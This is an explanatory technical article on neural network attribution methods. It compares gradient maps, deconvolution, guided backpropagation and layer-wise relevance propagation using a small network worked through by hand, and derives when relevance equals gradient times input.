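# Gradients and relevance propagation in neural network visualization: how the two backward passes are related

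## Two questions about a network's output: how it would change, and what it is made of

An attribution method takes a trained neural network and one input, such as a photograph, and scores each part of the input for its importance to the output. For images, the scores are usually shown as a heatmap the same size as the original, often with red for pixels that raised the output and blue for pixels that lowered it. Researchers use these heatmaps to check, for instance, whether a classifier relied on the object in a photograph or on its surroundings.

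Two families of attribution methods start at the output and work back through the network. Gradient methods use the chain rule to compute how the output would change if each input changed slightly. Relevance propagation divides the output into shares and passes them back, layer by layer, until every input has a share. The researchers who proposed layer-wise relevance propagation distinguished it from gradients, but the two computations are closely related despite their different aims.

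### The parts of a network

A neural network is a function built from many small steps of the same kind. It consists of units, also called neurons, which stand in layers and hold one number each. The first layer holds the input, for example the brightness of every pixel. A unit in a later layer forms a weighted sum of the units before it, adds a constant and applies a simple function to the result:

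$$z_j = \sum_i w_{ij}\,x_i + b_j, \qquad x_j = f(z_j)$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of unit $i$ in the earlier layer, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection from unit $i$ to unit $j$, and $b_j$ is the bias of unit $j$. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed during attribution.

The function $f$ is the activation function. Without it, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $f(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Many image networks also contain max-pooling layers, where each unit outputs the largest of a small group of neighbouring values.

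The forward run computes all these values from input to output. In a classifier, it ends with one number per class, the class score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The number to explain, written $S$ from here on, is usually the score before the softmax. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used this score in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* to generate artificial images that push one class as high as possible. They chose it because a class's probability can rise even if its own score doesn't, when the scores of the other classes fall. They also tried using the probabilities, but the resulting images were less clear.

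### Sensitivity and contribution

Suppose a network detects cars by giving each image a score $S$. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) distinguishes two questions about an image: what makes it more or less a car, and what makes it a car. The first is about sensitivity, or how $S$ would change if the image changed. The second is about contribution, and a full answer breaks $S$ into amounts that add up to it.

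A sum about money shows how far apart the answers can lie. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, imagine a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

The derivative of $C$ with respect to an investment is the extra capital per extra dollar. It is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, whatever the amounts, so a spare dollar should go into the second. If the person holds 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, the predicted capital is 115,000 dollars, of which 105,000 comes from the first investment and 10,000 from the second. (Ancona and colleagues misprint the last figure as 1,000, which is inconsistent with their own total of 115,000.) The first investment accounts for more than nine tenths of the capital,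 even though the second returns nearly ten times as much per dollar.

Both rankings are correct. Ancona and colleagues call the derivatives a local attribution, useful for finding the change to an input that would move the output most. They call the amounts a global attribution. The amounts depend on a reference point called the baseline, which here is an investor who has put in nothing.

In this linear model, each contribution is the input multiplied by its derivative. This product is called gradient × input, where the gradient is the list of all the derivatives. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) draws the same distinction for a linear image classifier. Sensitivity analysis scores a pixel by the size or the square of its weight, regardless of the pixel's value. A contribution is weight times value,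 so a feature counts only if the classifier is sensitive to it and the image contains it.

They also show the difference on a photograph of a scooter. The sensitivity map is noisy and marks parts of the empty street, while the relevance map marks only the scooter. They explain the marks on the street by saying that motorbike-like shapes there would raise the score. That is plausible, but a derivative strictly describes only tiny changes, and drawing a motorbike is a large one.

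### The chain rule as a backward pass

In the capital model the derivatives can be read straight off the formula. In a deep network an input acts on the score through many intermediate units, and the chain rule combines their effects. Write $g_j$ for the derivative of the score with respect to unit $j$. This is the backward signal of the unit: if $g_j = 2$, raising the unit's value by a small amount raises the score by twice that amount. The backward signal of a unit $i$ one layer earlier is then

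$$g_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, f'(z_j)\, g_j$$

The sum runs over all units $j$ that take input from unit $i$. A small increase in $x_i$ changes $z_j$ by $w_{ij}$ times as much. The slope $f'(z_j)$ of the activation function converts this into a change in $x_j$, and $g_j$ converts that into a change in the score. The computation starts at the output, where $g = 1$ because the derivative of the score with respect to itself is 1, and repeats the formula until it reaches the input. A backward pass is any computation that runs in this direction, layer by layer, using values stored during the forward run.

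Another way to compute the same derivative is to list every path from an input to the score, multiply the weights and slopes along each path, and add the products. Ancona and colleagues write the chain rule in this form. The number of paths multiplies with every layer, but a backward pass avoids listing them by summing the contributions at each unit before going further back. One forward run and one backward pass give the derivatives for all pixels. Methods that alter pixels one by one, or patch by patch, need a new forward run for each alteration, and Ancona and colleagues cite a case that took hours for a single image.

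Training uses the same procedure, known there as backpropagation, to compute the derivatives of an error with respect to the weights. For attribution, the weights stay fixed and the procedure computes the derivatives of the score with respect to the input.

A ReLU has slope 1 where its input is positive and slope 0 where its input is negative, so it either passes the backward signal through unchanged or blocks it. (The slope is undefined at exactly zero, where Simonyan and colleagues use 0.) For a maximum, a slight change in the largest input changes the result by the same amount, and a slight change in any other input has no effect. The largest input therefore receives the whole backward signal and the others receive none, which is called the max rule.

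### A network small enough to compute by hand

The following network has two inputs, three ReLU units, one maximum and no biases:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 3x_2), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + x_2)$$

$$m = \max(h_1, h_2), \qquad S = 2m + 4h_3$$

For the input $x = (2, 1)$, the weighted sums of the three ReLU units are 3, 1 and −1, so $h_1 = 3$, $h_2 = 1$ and $h_3 = 0$. The maximum is $m = 3$ and the score is $S = 2 \cdot 3 + 4 \cdot 0 = 6$.

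The backward pass starts with a signal of 1 at $S$ and takes four steps.

1. The score is $2m + 4h_3$, so $m$ receives 2 and $h_3$ receives 4.
2. Since $h_1$ is larger than $h_2$, the max rule gives $h_1$ the whole signal of 2 and $h_2$ nothing.
3. The weighted sum behind $h_1$ is positive, and its signal of 2 passes through the ReLU. The weighted sum behind $h_3$ is negative, and its signal of 4 stops there. The unit $h_2$ has no signal to pass on.
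4. Only $h_1$ still sends anything back, and both of its weights are 1. Each input receives $1 \cdot 2 = 2$.

| Unit | Value in the forward run | Backward signal |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | 6 | 1 |
| $m$ | 3 | 2 |
| $h_1$ | 3 | 2 |
| $h_2$ | 1 | 0 |
| $h_3$ | 0 | 4 |
| $x_1$ | 2 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 2 |

The gradient is (2, 2). As a check, raising $x_1$ from 2 to 2.1 raises $h_1$ to 3.1 and the score to 6.2, so the score increases by twice the change in $x_1$. The row for $h_3$ shows that a unit's backward signal can differ greatly from its value. This unit adds nothing to the score, but the score is more sensitive to it than to any other unit in the network.

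The gradient gives the correct slope only near the input where it was computed. If $x_1$ rises from 2 to 5, extrapolating with the slope of 2 gives a score of 12. The true score is 14, because $h_2$ exceeds $h_1$ once $x_1$ passes 4, and the slope is 4 beyond that point.

The contribution of each input to the score of 6 is harder to determine. Gradient × input gives $2 \cdot 2 = 4$ for $x_1$ and $1 \cdot 2 = 2$ for $x_2$, which add up to the score. Another reasonable approach is to measure an input's contribution by how much the score falls when that input is set to zero. Setting $x_1$ to zero leaves the score at 6, because $m$ drops to 1 but $h_3$ switches on and makes up the loss, so $x_1$ contributes 0. Setting $x_2$ to zero raises the score to 8, so $x_2$ contributes −2.

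No such conflict arises in the capital model, because removing the first investment lowers the output by exactly 105,000 dollars. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they compared, including gradient × input and relevance propagation, can match the effect of removal for every possible set of inputs unless the model behaves linearly. For a nonlinear network, "contribution" has no single meaning until someone chooses a rule for dividing the score among the inputs.

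### Where the two methods came from

Simonyan and colleagues introduced gradient maps for deep image classifiers in 2013, and noted that others had used a similar technique for Bayesian classifiers. They started from a linear model, in which the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters, and replaced the deep network with its best linear approximation around the given image, whose weights are the derivatives. Their saliency map shows the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel, or the largest of the three absolute values in a colour image. The maps could be used to locate objects, even though the network had been trained only on class labels. Combined with a colour-based segmentation step, they located objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge with an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. Ancona and colleagues point out that taking the absolute value hides whether a pixel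 counts for or against the class.

Two years later, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to decompose the score into signed amounts, one per pixel. Each unit receives a relevance $R$, its share of the score, and distributes it among the units that fed it. Montavon and colleagues compare this to current in an electrical circuit and credit Landecker and colleagues with an earlier propagation method of this type for hierarchical networks.

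Bach and colleagues explicitly distinguished their method from differentiation. They judged derivatives at the input point "not useful" for their aim, partly because a function's value at a point has no direct relationship to its slope there. They also wanted to explain a decision relative to the state of greatest uncertainty, where the classifier's output is zero, whereas the gradient may lead towards a nearby peak on the same side of that boundary. Their rules do not require an activation function to have a derivative. In their experiments on handwritten digits, they described LRP as "not making use of the gradient information".

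Although the two methods are used to answer different questions, their maps are often similar. The scooter maps look different, but they compare the gradient alone with a variant of LRP that handles positive and negative contributions separately. Much of the difference disappears when the gradient is multiplied by the input and LRP uses its basic rule. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, observed that LRP "does not obviously rely on gradients" and then showed that for a large class of networks it gives the same numbers as gradient × input. Ancona and colleagues also found the maps of several such methods "surprisingly similar" on a number of tasks.

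The same is true of the small network. Its whole score of 6 comes through $h_1$, whose value of 3 is the sum of 2 from $x_1$ and 1 from $x_2$. Dividing the 6 in that proportion gives 4 to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$, which matches gradient × input without using any derivatives.

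## One backward scheme with a rule for each kind of layer

Relevance propagation divided the score of 6 into 4 and 2 without using derivatives, but it followed the same path through the small network as the chain rule, from the score to the maximum, then to the ReLU units, then to the inputs. At each layer it needed only the amount arriving from above and values from the forward run. The gradient and relevance propagation are two cases of a general scheme that also includes several other visualization methods.

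The scheme starts with a forward pass that stores the value of every unit. The backward pass then assigns a starting number to the score and works through the layers in reverse, converting the signals on each layer's outputs into signals on its inputs. The method's designer chooses one conversion rule for each type of layer, and differentiation provides one possible set of rules.

Image classifiers mostly compute weighted sums, activation functions and maxima. A layer's weighted sums can be written as a matrix product. A convolution, which slides one small filter of weights across the image, is also a matrix product, and its matrix repeats the filter's weights and has zeros elsewhere.

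*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes each of three methods as a set of backward rules, one per operation. The visualization post in Hobson's LessWrong sequence *Neural Networks, More than you wanted to Show* (2022) lists several rules for each operation, and choosing one rule from each list gives a method.

The chain-rule formula given earlier handles a unit's activation function and its weighted sum together. To choose a rule for each separately, we write $g_j$ for the signal on the unit's value $x_j$ and $\tilde g_j$ for the signal on its weighted sum $z_j$. An activation rule turns $g_j$ into $\tilde g_j$. A matrix rule then turns the $\tilde g_j$ of a whole layer into the previous layer's signals $g_i$. For methods that pass back relevance, $R$ replaces $g$.

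### Rules for weighted sums

The gradient rule multiplies each signal by the weight of the connection and adds up the results:

$$g_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\tilde g_j$$

The value $x_i$ doesn't appear, so an input of zero can still receive a large signal.

Hobson's other option is the normalized rule, which divides the signal in proportion to what each input contributed to the weighted sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\,\tilde R_j$$

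An input of zero receives no relevance. The normalized rule is the basic rule of LRP, usually called LRP-0, though *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists it as the z-rule. Published versions differ on whether the denominator includes the bias. Samek and colleagues leave it out, while *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), which documents a software package for attribution, includes it. Both versions give the same result for the small network because it has no biases.

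Division causes trouble when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 1 and its inputs contribute 5 and −4.99, which add up to 0.01. The rule hands one input a relevance of 500 and the other −499. LRP-ε reduces such numbers by adding a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the size of the denominator:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{s_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(s_j)}\,\tilde R_j, \qquad s_j = \sum_k x_k w_{kj}$$

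The sign function is 1 for positive sums and −1 for negative ones, so $\varepsilon$ always moves the denominator away from zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two inputs receive about 45.5 and −45.4. These add up to only 0.09, so most of the unit's relevance is lost. A unit whose weighted sum is large compared with $\varepsilon$ loses very little. LRP-ε therefore also weakens the signals of units with small sums, and *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) lists noise reduction among the reasons for using it.

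### Rules for activation functions and maxima

For an activation function $f$, the menu has four rules:

| Rule | Signal passed back, $\tilde g$ | Effect at a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative | $f'(z)\,g$ | passes $g$ if $z$ is positive, otherwise 0 |
| Slope | $\dfrac{f(z)}{z}\,g$ | passes $g$ if $z$ is positive, otherwise 0 |
| Ignore | $g$ | always passes $g$ |
| Repeat | $f(g)$ | passes $g$ if $g$ is positive, otherwise 0 |

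The derivative rule multiplies the signal by the slope of the curve at $z$, while the slope rule multiplies it by $f(z)/z$, the slope of a straight line from the origin to the same point on the curve. The two slopes are equal for a ReLU but can differ greatly for curved functions. For example, the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that levels off at 1 and −1, is 0.96 at $z = 2$. Its derivative there is 0.07 because the curve is almost flat, so the derivative rule blocks most of the signal. The slope rule multiplies the signal by $0.96 / 2 = 0.48$ and passes nearly half of it. Hobson requires $f(0) = 0$ because otherwise $f(z)/z$ grows without limit as $z$ approaches zero.

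The repeat rule applies the activation function again, to the backward signal. It doesn't depend on $z$, so a ReLU that was inactive in the forward pass can still send a signal back.

For maxima, the menu includes the max rule already used for the gradient:

$$g_i = \begin{cases} g_m & \text{if } x_i \text{ is the largest input of } m \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Other rules for a maximum are possible, but all the methods compared below use this one.

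Some combinations of matrix and activation rules contradict each other. Hobson tests them with a layer that multiplies every value by a constant, say 3. One can write this layer as a matrix product, in which each unit has a single input with weight 3, or as the activation function $f(z) = 3z$, and the backward pass should give the same result for both. The gradient rule for matrices multiplies the signal by 3, as do the derivative, slope and repeat rules for activations. The normalized rule for matrices leaves the signal unchanged, because the only input receives all of it. The ignore rule for activations also leaves it unchanged. The gradient rule is therefore consistent with derivative, slope and repeat, and the normalized rule is consistent with ignore.

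### Four methods on the small network

Four published methods correspond to the following choices. The last column shows the values each method assigns to the two inputs of the small network at $x = (2, 1)$.

| Method | Weighted sums | ReLU | Maximum | Starting number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | gradient | derivative | max rule | 1 | (2, 2) |
| Deconvolution | gradient | repeat | max rule | 1 | (−2, 6) |
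| Guided backpropagation | gradient | derivative and repeat | max rule | 1 | (2, 2) |
| LRP-0 | normalized | ignore | max rule | 6 | (4, 2) |

Like the gradient, the other three methods need only one forward run and one backward pass. Each rule is also local, using only the signals on a layer's outputs, the layer's weights and the values stored there, so a designer can replace the rule in one layer without changing the rules in the others.

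### Deconvolution

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to see which pattern in an image activated a particular unit of a network. They attached a "deconvnet", a second network that runs the same operations in reverse. It starts with the value of the chosen unit and sets all other units in that layer to zero. At each layer it then unpools, rectifies and filters. Unpooling puts each signal back at the position of the original maximum, which the forward pass recorded in a "switch". Rectifying applies a ReLU to the signal. Zeiler and Fergus argued that the units' values in the forward pass are never negative, so a valid reconstruction shouldn't be negative either. Filtering applies the original weights in reverse.

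Two of deconvolution's three steps are ordinary differentiation, although the method was presented as a reconstruction. Simonyan and colleagues compared the formulas layer by layer and found that filtering is the chain rule for a convolution and the switch is the chain rule for a maximum. Only the ReLU step differs. The gradient blocks the backward signal where the forward input was negative, while deconvolution blocks it where the signal itself is negative. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) calls deconvolution's ReLU step the "backward ReLU".

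In the small network, the difference shows up at $h_3$, which is off for $x = (2, 1)$. As in the gradient computation, $m$ receives 2 and $h_3$ receives 4, and the max rule sends the 2 to $h_1$. Both signals are positive, so deconvolution passes both. The weights then give

$$x_1:\ 1\cdot 2 + (-1)\cdot 4 = -2, \qquad x_2:\ 1\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 4 = 6$$

(Starting from the score of 6, as Zeiler and Fergus would, multiplies both numbers by 6 and changes nothing else.)

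Deconvolution's numbers are the gradient at a different input, such as $(1, 2)$, where $h_3$ is on. It is hard to say what they measure at this input. They aren't sensitivities here, because raising $x_1$ slightly raises the score, but deconvolution gives $x_1$ a negative number. They also don't add up to the score, with or without multiplying by the inputs.

The input affects the result only through the maximum. Ignoring ties, deconvolution can produce only two maps for this network, (−2, 6) when $h_1$ is larger than $h_2$ and (0, −2) when $h_2$ is larger. Samek and colleagues note that in networks without pooling, the method uses no information about the individual image beyond the value it starts from, and shows average features instead of explaining that image.

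Hobson points out another drawback, that the repeat rule is nonlinear in the backward signal. Suppose someone wants to know what counts against the class and starts the pass with −1 instead of 1. The gradient changes sign, to (−2, −2). Deconvolution gives (0, 0), because every signal reaching a ReLU is now negative or zero.

### Guided backpropagation

In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) ran into the problem with pooling when they visualized image classifiers built without max-pooling. These networks shrink the image using convolutions that move across it in larger steps. Deconvolution gave clear pictures for the lowest layers but no recognizable structure for the higher ones. The group's explanation was that a unit in a higher layer responds to many different patterns, so no single picture can represent it unless the method takes a particular image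 into account.

They therefore combined the two ways of passing a ReLU. Guided backpropagation blocks a signal if the forward input was negative or if the signal itself is negative:

$$\tilde g_j = \begin{cases} g_j & \text{if } z_j > 0 \text{ and } g_j > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The forward condition makes the result depend on the image, so the method no longer needs switches. The backward condition removes signals from units that would lower the activation under study.

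For $x = (2, 1)$, guided backpropagation gives (2, 2), the same as the gradient. The two methods agree for every input to this network because the last layer's weights, 2 and 4, are positive, so no ReLU receives a negative signal. They differ when a ReLU that is on receives a negative signal. For example, if the score is $S = 2m - 4h_3$ instead, the input $(1, 2)$ gives $h_1 = 3$, $h_2 = 0$, $h_3 = 1$ and $S = 2$. The gradient is (6, −2), but guided backpropagation discards the signal of −4 at $h_3$ and gives (2, 2). Its value for $x_2$ is positive, although raising $x_2$ lowers the score.

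Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the result is an "imputed" gradient and not a true one, and they justify it by the quality of the images. To compare the methods fairly, they added max-pooling to the trained network so that deconvolution would have switches to use. Guided backpropagation gave sharp images with or without switches, while deconvolution failed completely without them. Because adding pooling after training might have put deconvolution at a disadvantage, they repeated the comparison on a network trained with pooling, and guided backpropagation again gave cleaner images. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) also reports that on ResNet34, another image classifier, guided backpropagation gives slightly sharper maps than the gradient, with fewer high-scoring pixels. But sharpness is weak evidence that a map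 describes the network correctly. Discarding all negative signals is bound to remove some clutter, but in the example above it also removed the only important information about $x_2$.

### LRP-0 and the effect of ε

LRP-0 divides up the score, so it starts with the score itself, which is 6. The score is the sum of $2m = 6$ and $4h_3 = 0$, so $m$ receives 6 and $h_3$ receives 0. The max rule passes the 6 to $h_1$, the ReLU step leaves it unchanged, and the normalized rule divides it into 4 and 2 as before.

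LRP can pass relevance through the ReLU unchanged without repeating deconvolution's mistake at $h_3$. A unit that is off has a value of zero, so it contributes nothing to the layer above and receives no relevance from it that the ReLU would need to block.

Samek and colleagues saw a further benefit in ignoring the ReLU. The gradient is multiplied by either 0 or 1 at each ReLU, so it can jump when a tiny change in the image switches a unit on. They argued that LRP avoids this because it doesn't multiply by a discontinuous function. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) found such jumps in practice. They tracked the classifier VGG-16's score for "barbell" over consecutive video frames of a weightlifter, and the gradient changed much faster than the score.

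For LRP-0, however, the argument fails. In the small network, $h_3$ switches on as soon as $x_2$ exceeds $x_1$. Moving from $(2, 1.99)$ to $(2, 2.01)$ raises the score only from 7.98 to 8.06, but it has a drastic effect on the relevances:

| Input | LRP-0 | LRP-ε with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.99) | (4.00, 3.98) | (3.85, 3.83) |
| (2, 2.01) | (−4.00, 12.06) | (3.14, 4.60) |

At the second input, $h_3$ has a relevance of 0.04. Its value of 0.01 is the sum of −2 and 2.01, so the normalized rule splits the relevance into −8 for $x_1$ and 8.04 for $x_2$. The division reintroduces the jump that the derivative rule would cause at the ReLU. Adding $\varepsilon$ to the denominator removes the jump, because the relevance that $h_3$ passes on then grows gradually from zero.

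Samek and colleagues used LRP-ε in their experiments, with ε set to 0.01 and 100, and a variant that treats positive and negative contributions separately. Their argument is sounder for the resulting maps than for LRP-0 maps, although the max rule can still cause a jump when a different input becomes the largest.

### Choosing a combination

The scheme doesn't determine what the numbers from a given combination of rules mean, so their interpretation needs a separate justification. The gradient measures sensitivity because the chain rule is a theorem about small changes, and LRP-0 divides up the score because its designers required the shares to add up. Passing Hobson's test with the constant doesn't justify an interpretation, since deconvolution passes it and still gives numbers that are neither sensitivities nor shares of the score.

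The same operation can also have different rules in different layers. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tested deconvolution and guided backpropagation with the modified ReLU rule either throughout the network or only in its convolutional layers. Users of LRP often assign different rules to different layers. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, such mixtures have matched networks' behaviour better in experiments than any single rule. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* objects that the user then has to tune the constants or the mixture for each dataset. This objection matters most when the user judges a setting by how the maps look, because a mixture chosen to highlight the expected object can hide a network's reliance on something else.

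Samek and colleagues tried to measure the quality of heatmaps instead of judging it by eye. They altered regions of an image in the order a heatmap ranked them and tracked the effect on the classifier. On three large image collections, LRP did better than both the gradient and deconvolution. All five researchers had helped to invent LRP, but anyone can run the test. A larger limitation is that the test alters whole regions, whereas a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, so a poor result on the test doesn't show that the gradient is wrong about sensitivity.

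## When relevance equals gradient times input

For the small network at $x = (2, 1)$, LRP-0 and gradient × input both assign 4 to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$. The two methods agree at every input of every network made of weighted sums, ReLUs and maxima, as long as they handle biases the same way and start their backward passes from matching values. The proof is a short change of variables that also shows what LRP-0 computes when the activation function isn't a ReLU.

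### The change of variables

LRP-0 passes back relevances. Suppose we write each relevance as the unit's value times another number $g$, and keep track of $g$ instead:

$$R_i = x_i\,g_i, \qquad \tilde R_j = z_j\,\tilde g_j$$

The tilde again marks the signal on a unit's weighted sum $z_j$, which here includes the bias. Every rule for $R$ becomes a rule for $g$.

For weighted sums, substituting both expressions into the normalized rule gives

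$$x_i\,g_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\; z_j\,\tilde g_j = x_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,\tilde g_j$$

The denominator cancels, and dividing by $x_i$ leaves $g_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\tilde g_j$. This is the gradient's rule for weighted sums. (If $x_i$ is zero, the relevance is zero whatever $g_i$ is, so we can use the same formula there.)

At an activation function, LRP-0 passes the relevance on unchanged, so $\tilde R_j = R_j$. The unit's value is $x_j = f(z_j)$, and the equation becomes $z_j\,\tilde g_j = f(z_j)\,g_j$, or

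$$\tilde g_j = \frac{f(z_j)}{z_j}\,g_j$$

The rule "ignore the activation function" becomes the slope rule. The max rule stays the same because the largest input equals the maximum, so passing all of $R$ to that input also passes all of $g$ to it. The starting number changes from $S$ to 1 because $S = S \cdot 1$.

| Step | Rule for $R$ | Rule for $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the score | $S$ | 1 |
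| Weighted sum | normalized | gradient |
| Activation function | ignore | slope |
| Maximum | max rule | max rule |

LRP-0 is therefore a gradient computation that uses the slope rule instead of the derivative rule and then multiplies the result by the input. The normalized rule passed the earlier consistency test only with "ignore", and the gradient rule passed it with "slope", because the two pairs describe the same computation in different variables.

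For a ReLU, the slope and the derivative are both 1 above zero and both 0 below it. The substitution then changes nothing, $g_i$ is the derivative of the score, and

$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

In the small network, multiplying each unit's value by its backward signal gives the relevances that LRP-0 found by division:

| Unit | Value | Backward signal $g$ | Relevance $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
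| $S$ | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| $m$ | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| $h_1$ | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| $h_2$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $h_3$ | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Two of the units have no relevance, $h_3$ because its value is zero and $h_2$ because changing it doesn't change the score.

### Three published proofs

Shrikumar and colleagues proved the equality by following relevance through two layers in a row. In the small network, the share that reaches $x_1$ through $h_1$ and $m$ is

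$$\frac{x_1 \cdot 1}{h_1}\cdot\frac{2m}{S}\cdot S$$

Since $m = h_1$ here, the value of the middle unit appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The last denominator cancels against the starting relevance. This leaves $x_1 \cdot 1 \cdot 2 = 4$, the input times the weights along the path. In a deeper network, every intermediate denominator cancels in the same way.

Later in 2016, Kindermans, Müller and colleagues proved by induction, in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks*, that relevance equals value times derivative for ReLU and max-pooling. They assumed that the equality holds in one layer and showed that it must then hold one layer further down. To include biases, they treated each bias as the weight on a connection from an extra input that is always 1.

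Ancona and colleagues extended the result to other activation functions. They wrote the chain rule as a sum over all paths from an input to the score, and then replaced the derivative $f'(z)$ at each unit by a function of their choice. With $f(z)/z$ as the replacement, their Proposition 1 gives LRP:

$$R_i = x_i \sum_{\text{paths}} \Big( \prod_{\text{links}} w \prod_{\text{units}} \frac{f(z)}{z} \Big)$$

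According to the first part of their Proposition 3, LRP equals gradient × input for ReLU networks because the two slopes coincide. The second part concerns DeepLIFT, a method by Shrikumar's group that compares each unit's value with its value for a baseline input. LRP gives the same result as DeepLIFT's basic rule with an all-zero baseline if the network has no biases and $f(0) = 0$.

The reformulation also makes LRP easier to implement, because standard neural network software already computes gradients and lets the user replace the derivative of a single operation. Ancona and colleagues needed five lines of code to replace the derivative of the activation function with $f(z)/z$. They then ran an ordinary gradient computation and multiplied the result by the input to get the LRP map.

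It also removes the division that made LRP-0 unstable. Shrikumar and colleagues pointed out that LRP-ε approaches gradient × input as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. Large numbers can still occur, but their origin is easier to see. The unit that split a relevance of 1 into 500 and −499 had a weighted sum of 0.01, so its backward signal must be 100. The large shares therefore come from a score that is extremely sensitive to that unit. Similarly, LRP-0 jumped when $h_3$ switched on because the gradient jumps there, from (2, 2) to (−2, 6).

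### Conditions for the equality

The first condition is that $\varepsilon$ is negligible. Ancona and colleagues state their propositions for LRP-ε, but their proof assumes a stabilizing term small enough to leave out. The change of variables shows what happens otherwise. The rule for weighted sums becomes

$$g_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{|z_j|}{|z_j| + \varepsilon}\,\tilde g_j$$

Each unit's signal shrinks by a factor between 0 and 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the small network at $(2, 1)$ gives about 3.81 and 1.90 instead of 4 and 2. At $(2, 2.01)$, the weighted sum of $h_3$ is only 0.01, so its signal shrinks to 1/11 of its size. LRP-ε is thus gradient × input with the signals of barely active units reduced. An $\varepsilon$ of 100, one of the settings Samek and colleagues used, is unlikely to be negligible.

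The denominator equals $z_j$ and cancels only if it also includes the bias. If the rule leaves the bias out, the inputs receive the bias's share as well, and the shares no longer match gradient times input.

The starting values also have to match, so a relevance pass that starts from $S$ corresponds to a gradient pass that starts from 1. A network that ends in a sigmoid, the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ that turns a score into a probability, causes a problem because its output is 0.5 when the score is zero. This leaves relevance to distribute even when the inputs contribute nothing in total. Shrikumar and colleagues avoided this by explaining the score before the final sigmoid.

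The last condition concerns the activation function. Shrikumar and colleagues state the result for piecewise linear activations, which is slightly too broad. The slope from the origin equals the derivative only where $f(z) = z\,f'(z)$. *Efficient and Flexible Neural Network Training Through Layer-wise Feedback Propagation* (Weber, Berend and colleagues, 2023) gives the same condition for a related theorem. A continuous function satisfies it everywhere only if its graph consists of two straight rays that meet at the origin. The ReLU qualifies, and so does the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. A ReLU capped at 6 is piecewise linear but doesn't qualify, because at $z = 8$ its derivative is 0 while its slope from the origin is $6/8 = 0.75$.

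### LRP without gradients, and the effect of the input

*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016), a follow-up by the inventors of LRP, repeats that the method "does not use gradients", unlike the backpropagation used in training. This seems to contradict the proofs, but it correctly describes the procedure, which divides a score in proportion to contributions without differentiating anything. For ReLU networks, LRP-0 still gives the same numbers as multiplying the gradient by the input. An argument that gradients are unsuitable for explaining a ReLU network's decisions therefore can't count in favour of LRP-0, unless the objection is that gradients alone leave out the multiplication by the input.

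Bach and colleagues also called their approach more general because it needs no derivatives. They are right about functions whose slope and derivative differ. For example, a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at $z = 0$ has a derivative of zero everywhere else, so the gradient carries no information back. The slope rule still passes back $1/z$ times $g$ whenever the unit is on.

For ReLU networks, an LRP-0 map differs from a gradient map only in being multiplied by the input. This multiplication often makes the map look sharper, but Ancona and colleagues note that it is unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the image itself. If black pixels have the value 0, the product is zero at every black pixel, whatever the gradient is there. Kindermans and colleagues observed this effect on handwritten digits. The gradient map of a 4 highlighted the gap between its two upper strokes, which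 makes sense because closing the gap would turn the 4 into something like a 9. The LRP map had almost no relevance outside the digit.

They also tested the effect of making the black pixels no longer exactly zero. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 200 ReLU units on images scaled from 0 to 1 and added random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.8. The LRP map was very crisp without noise but deteriorated as the noise grew. The gradient map had a noisy background from the start and remained fairly stable. The evaluation was preliminary and relied on looking at the maps, but one would expect this result from multiplying a stable gradient by a noisy image.

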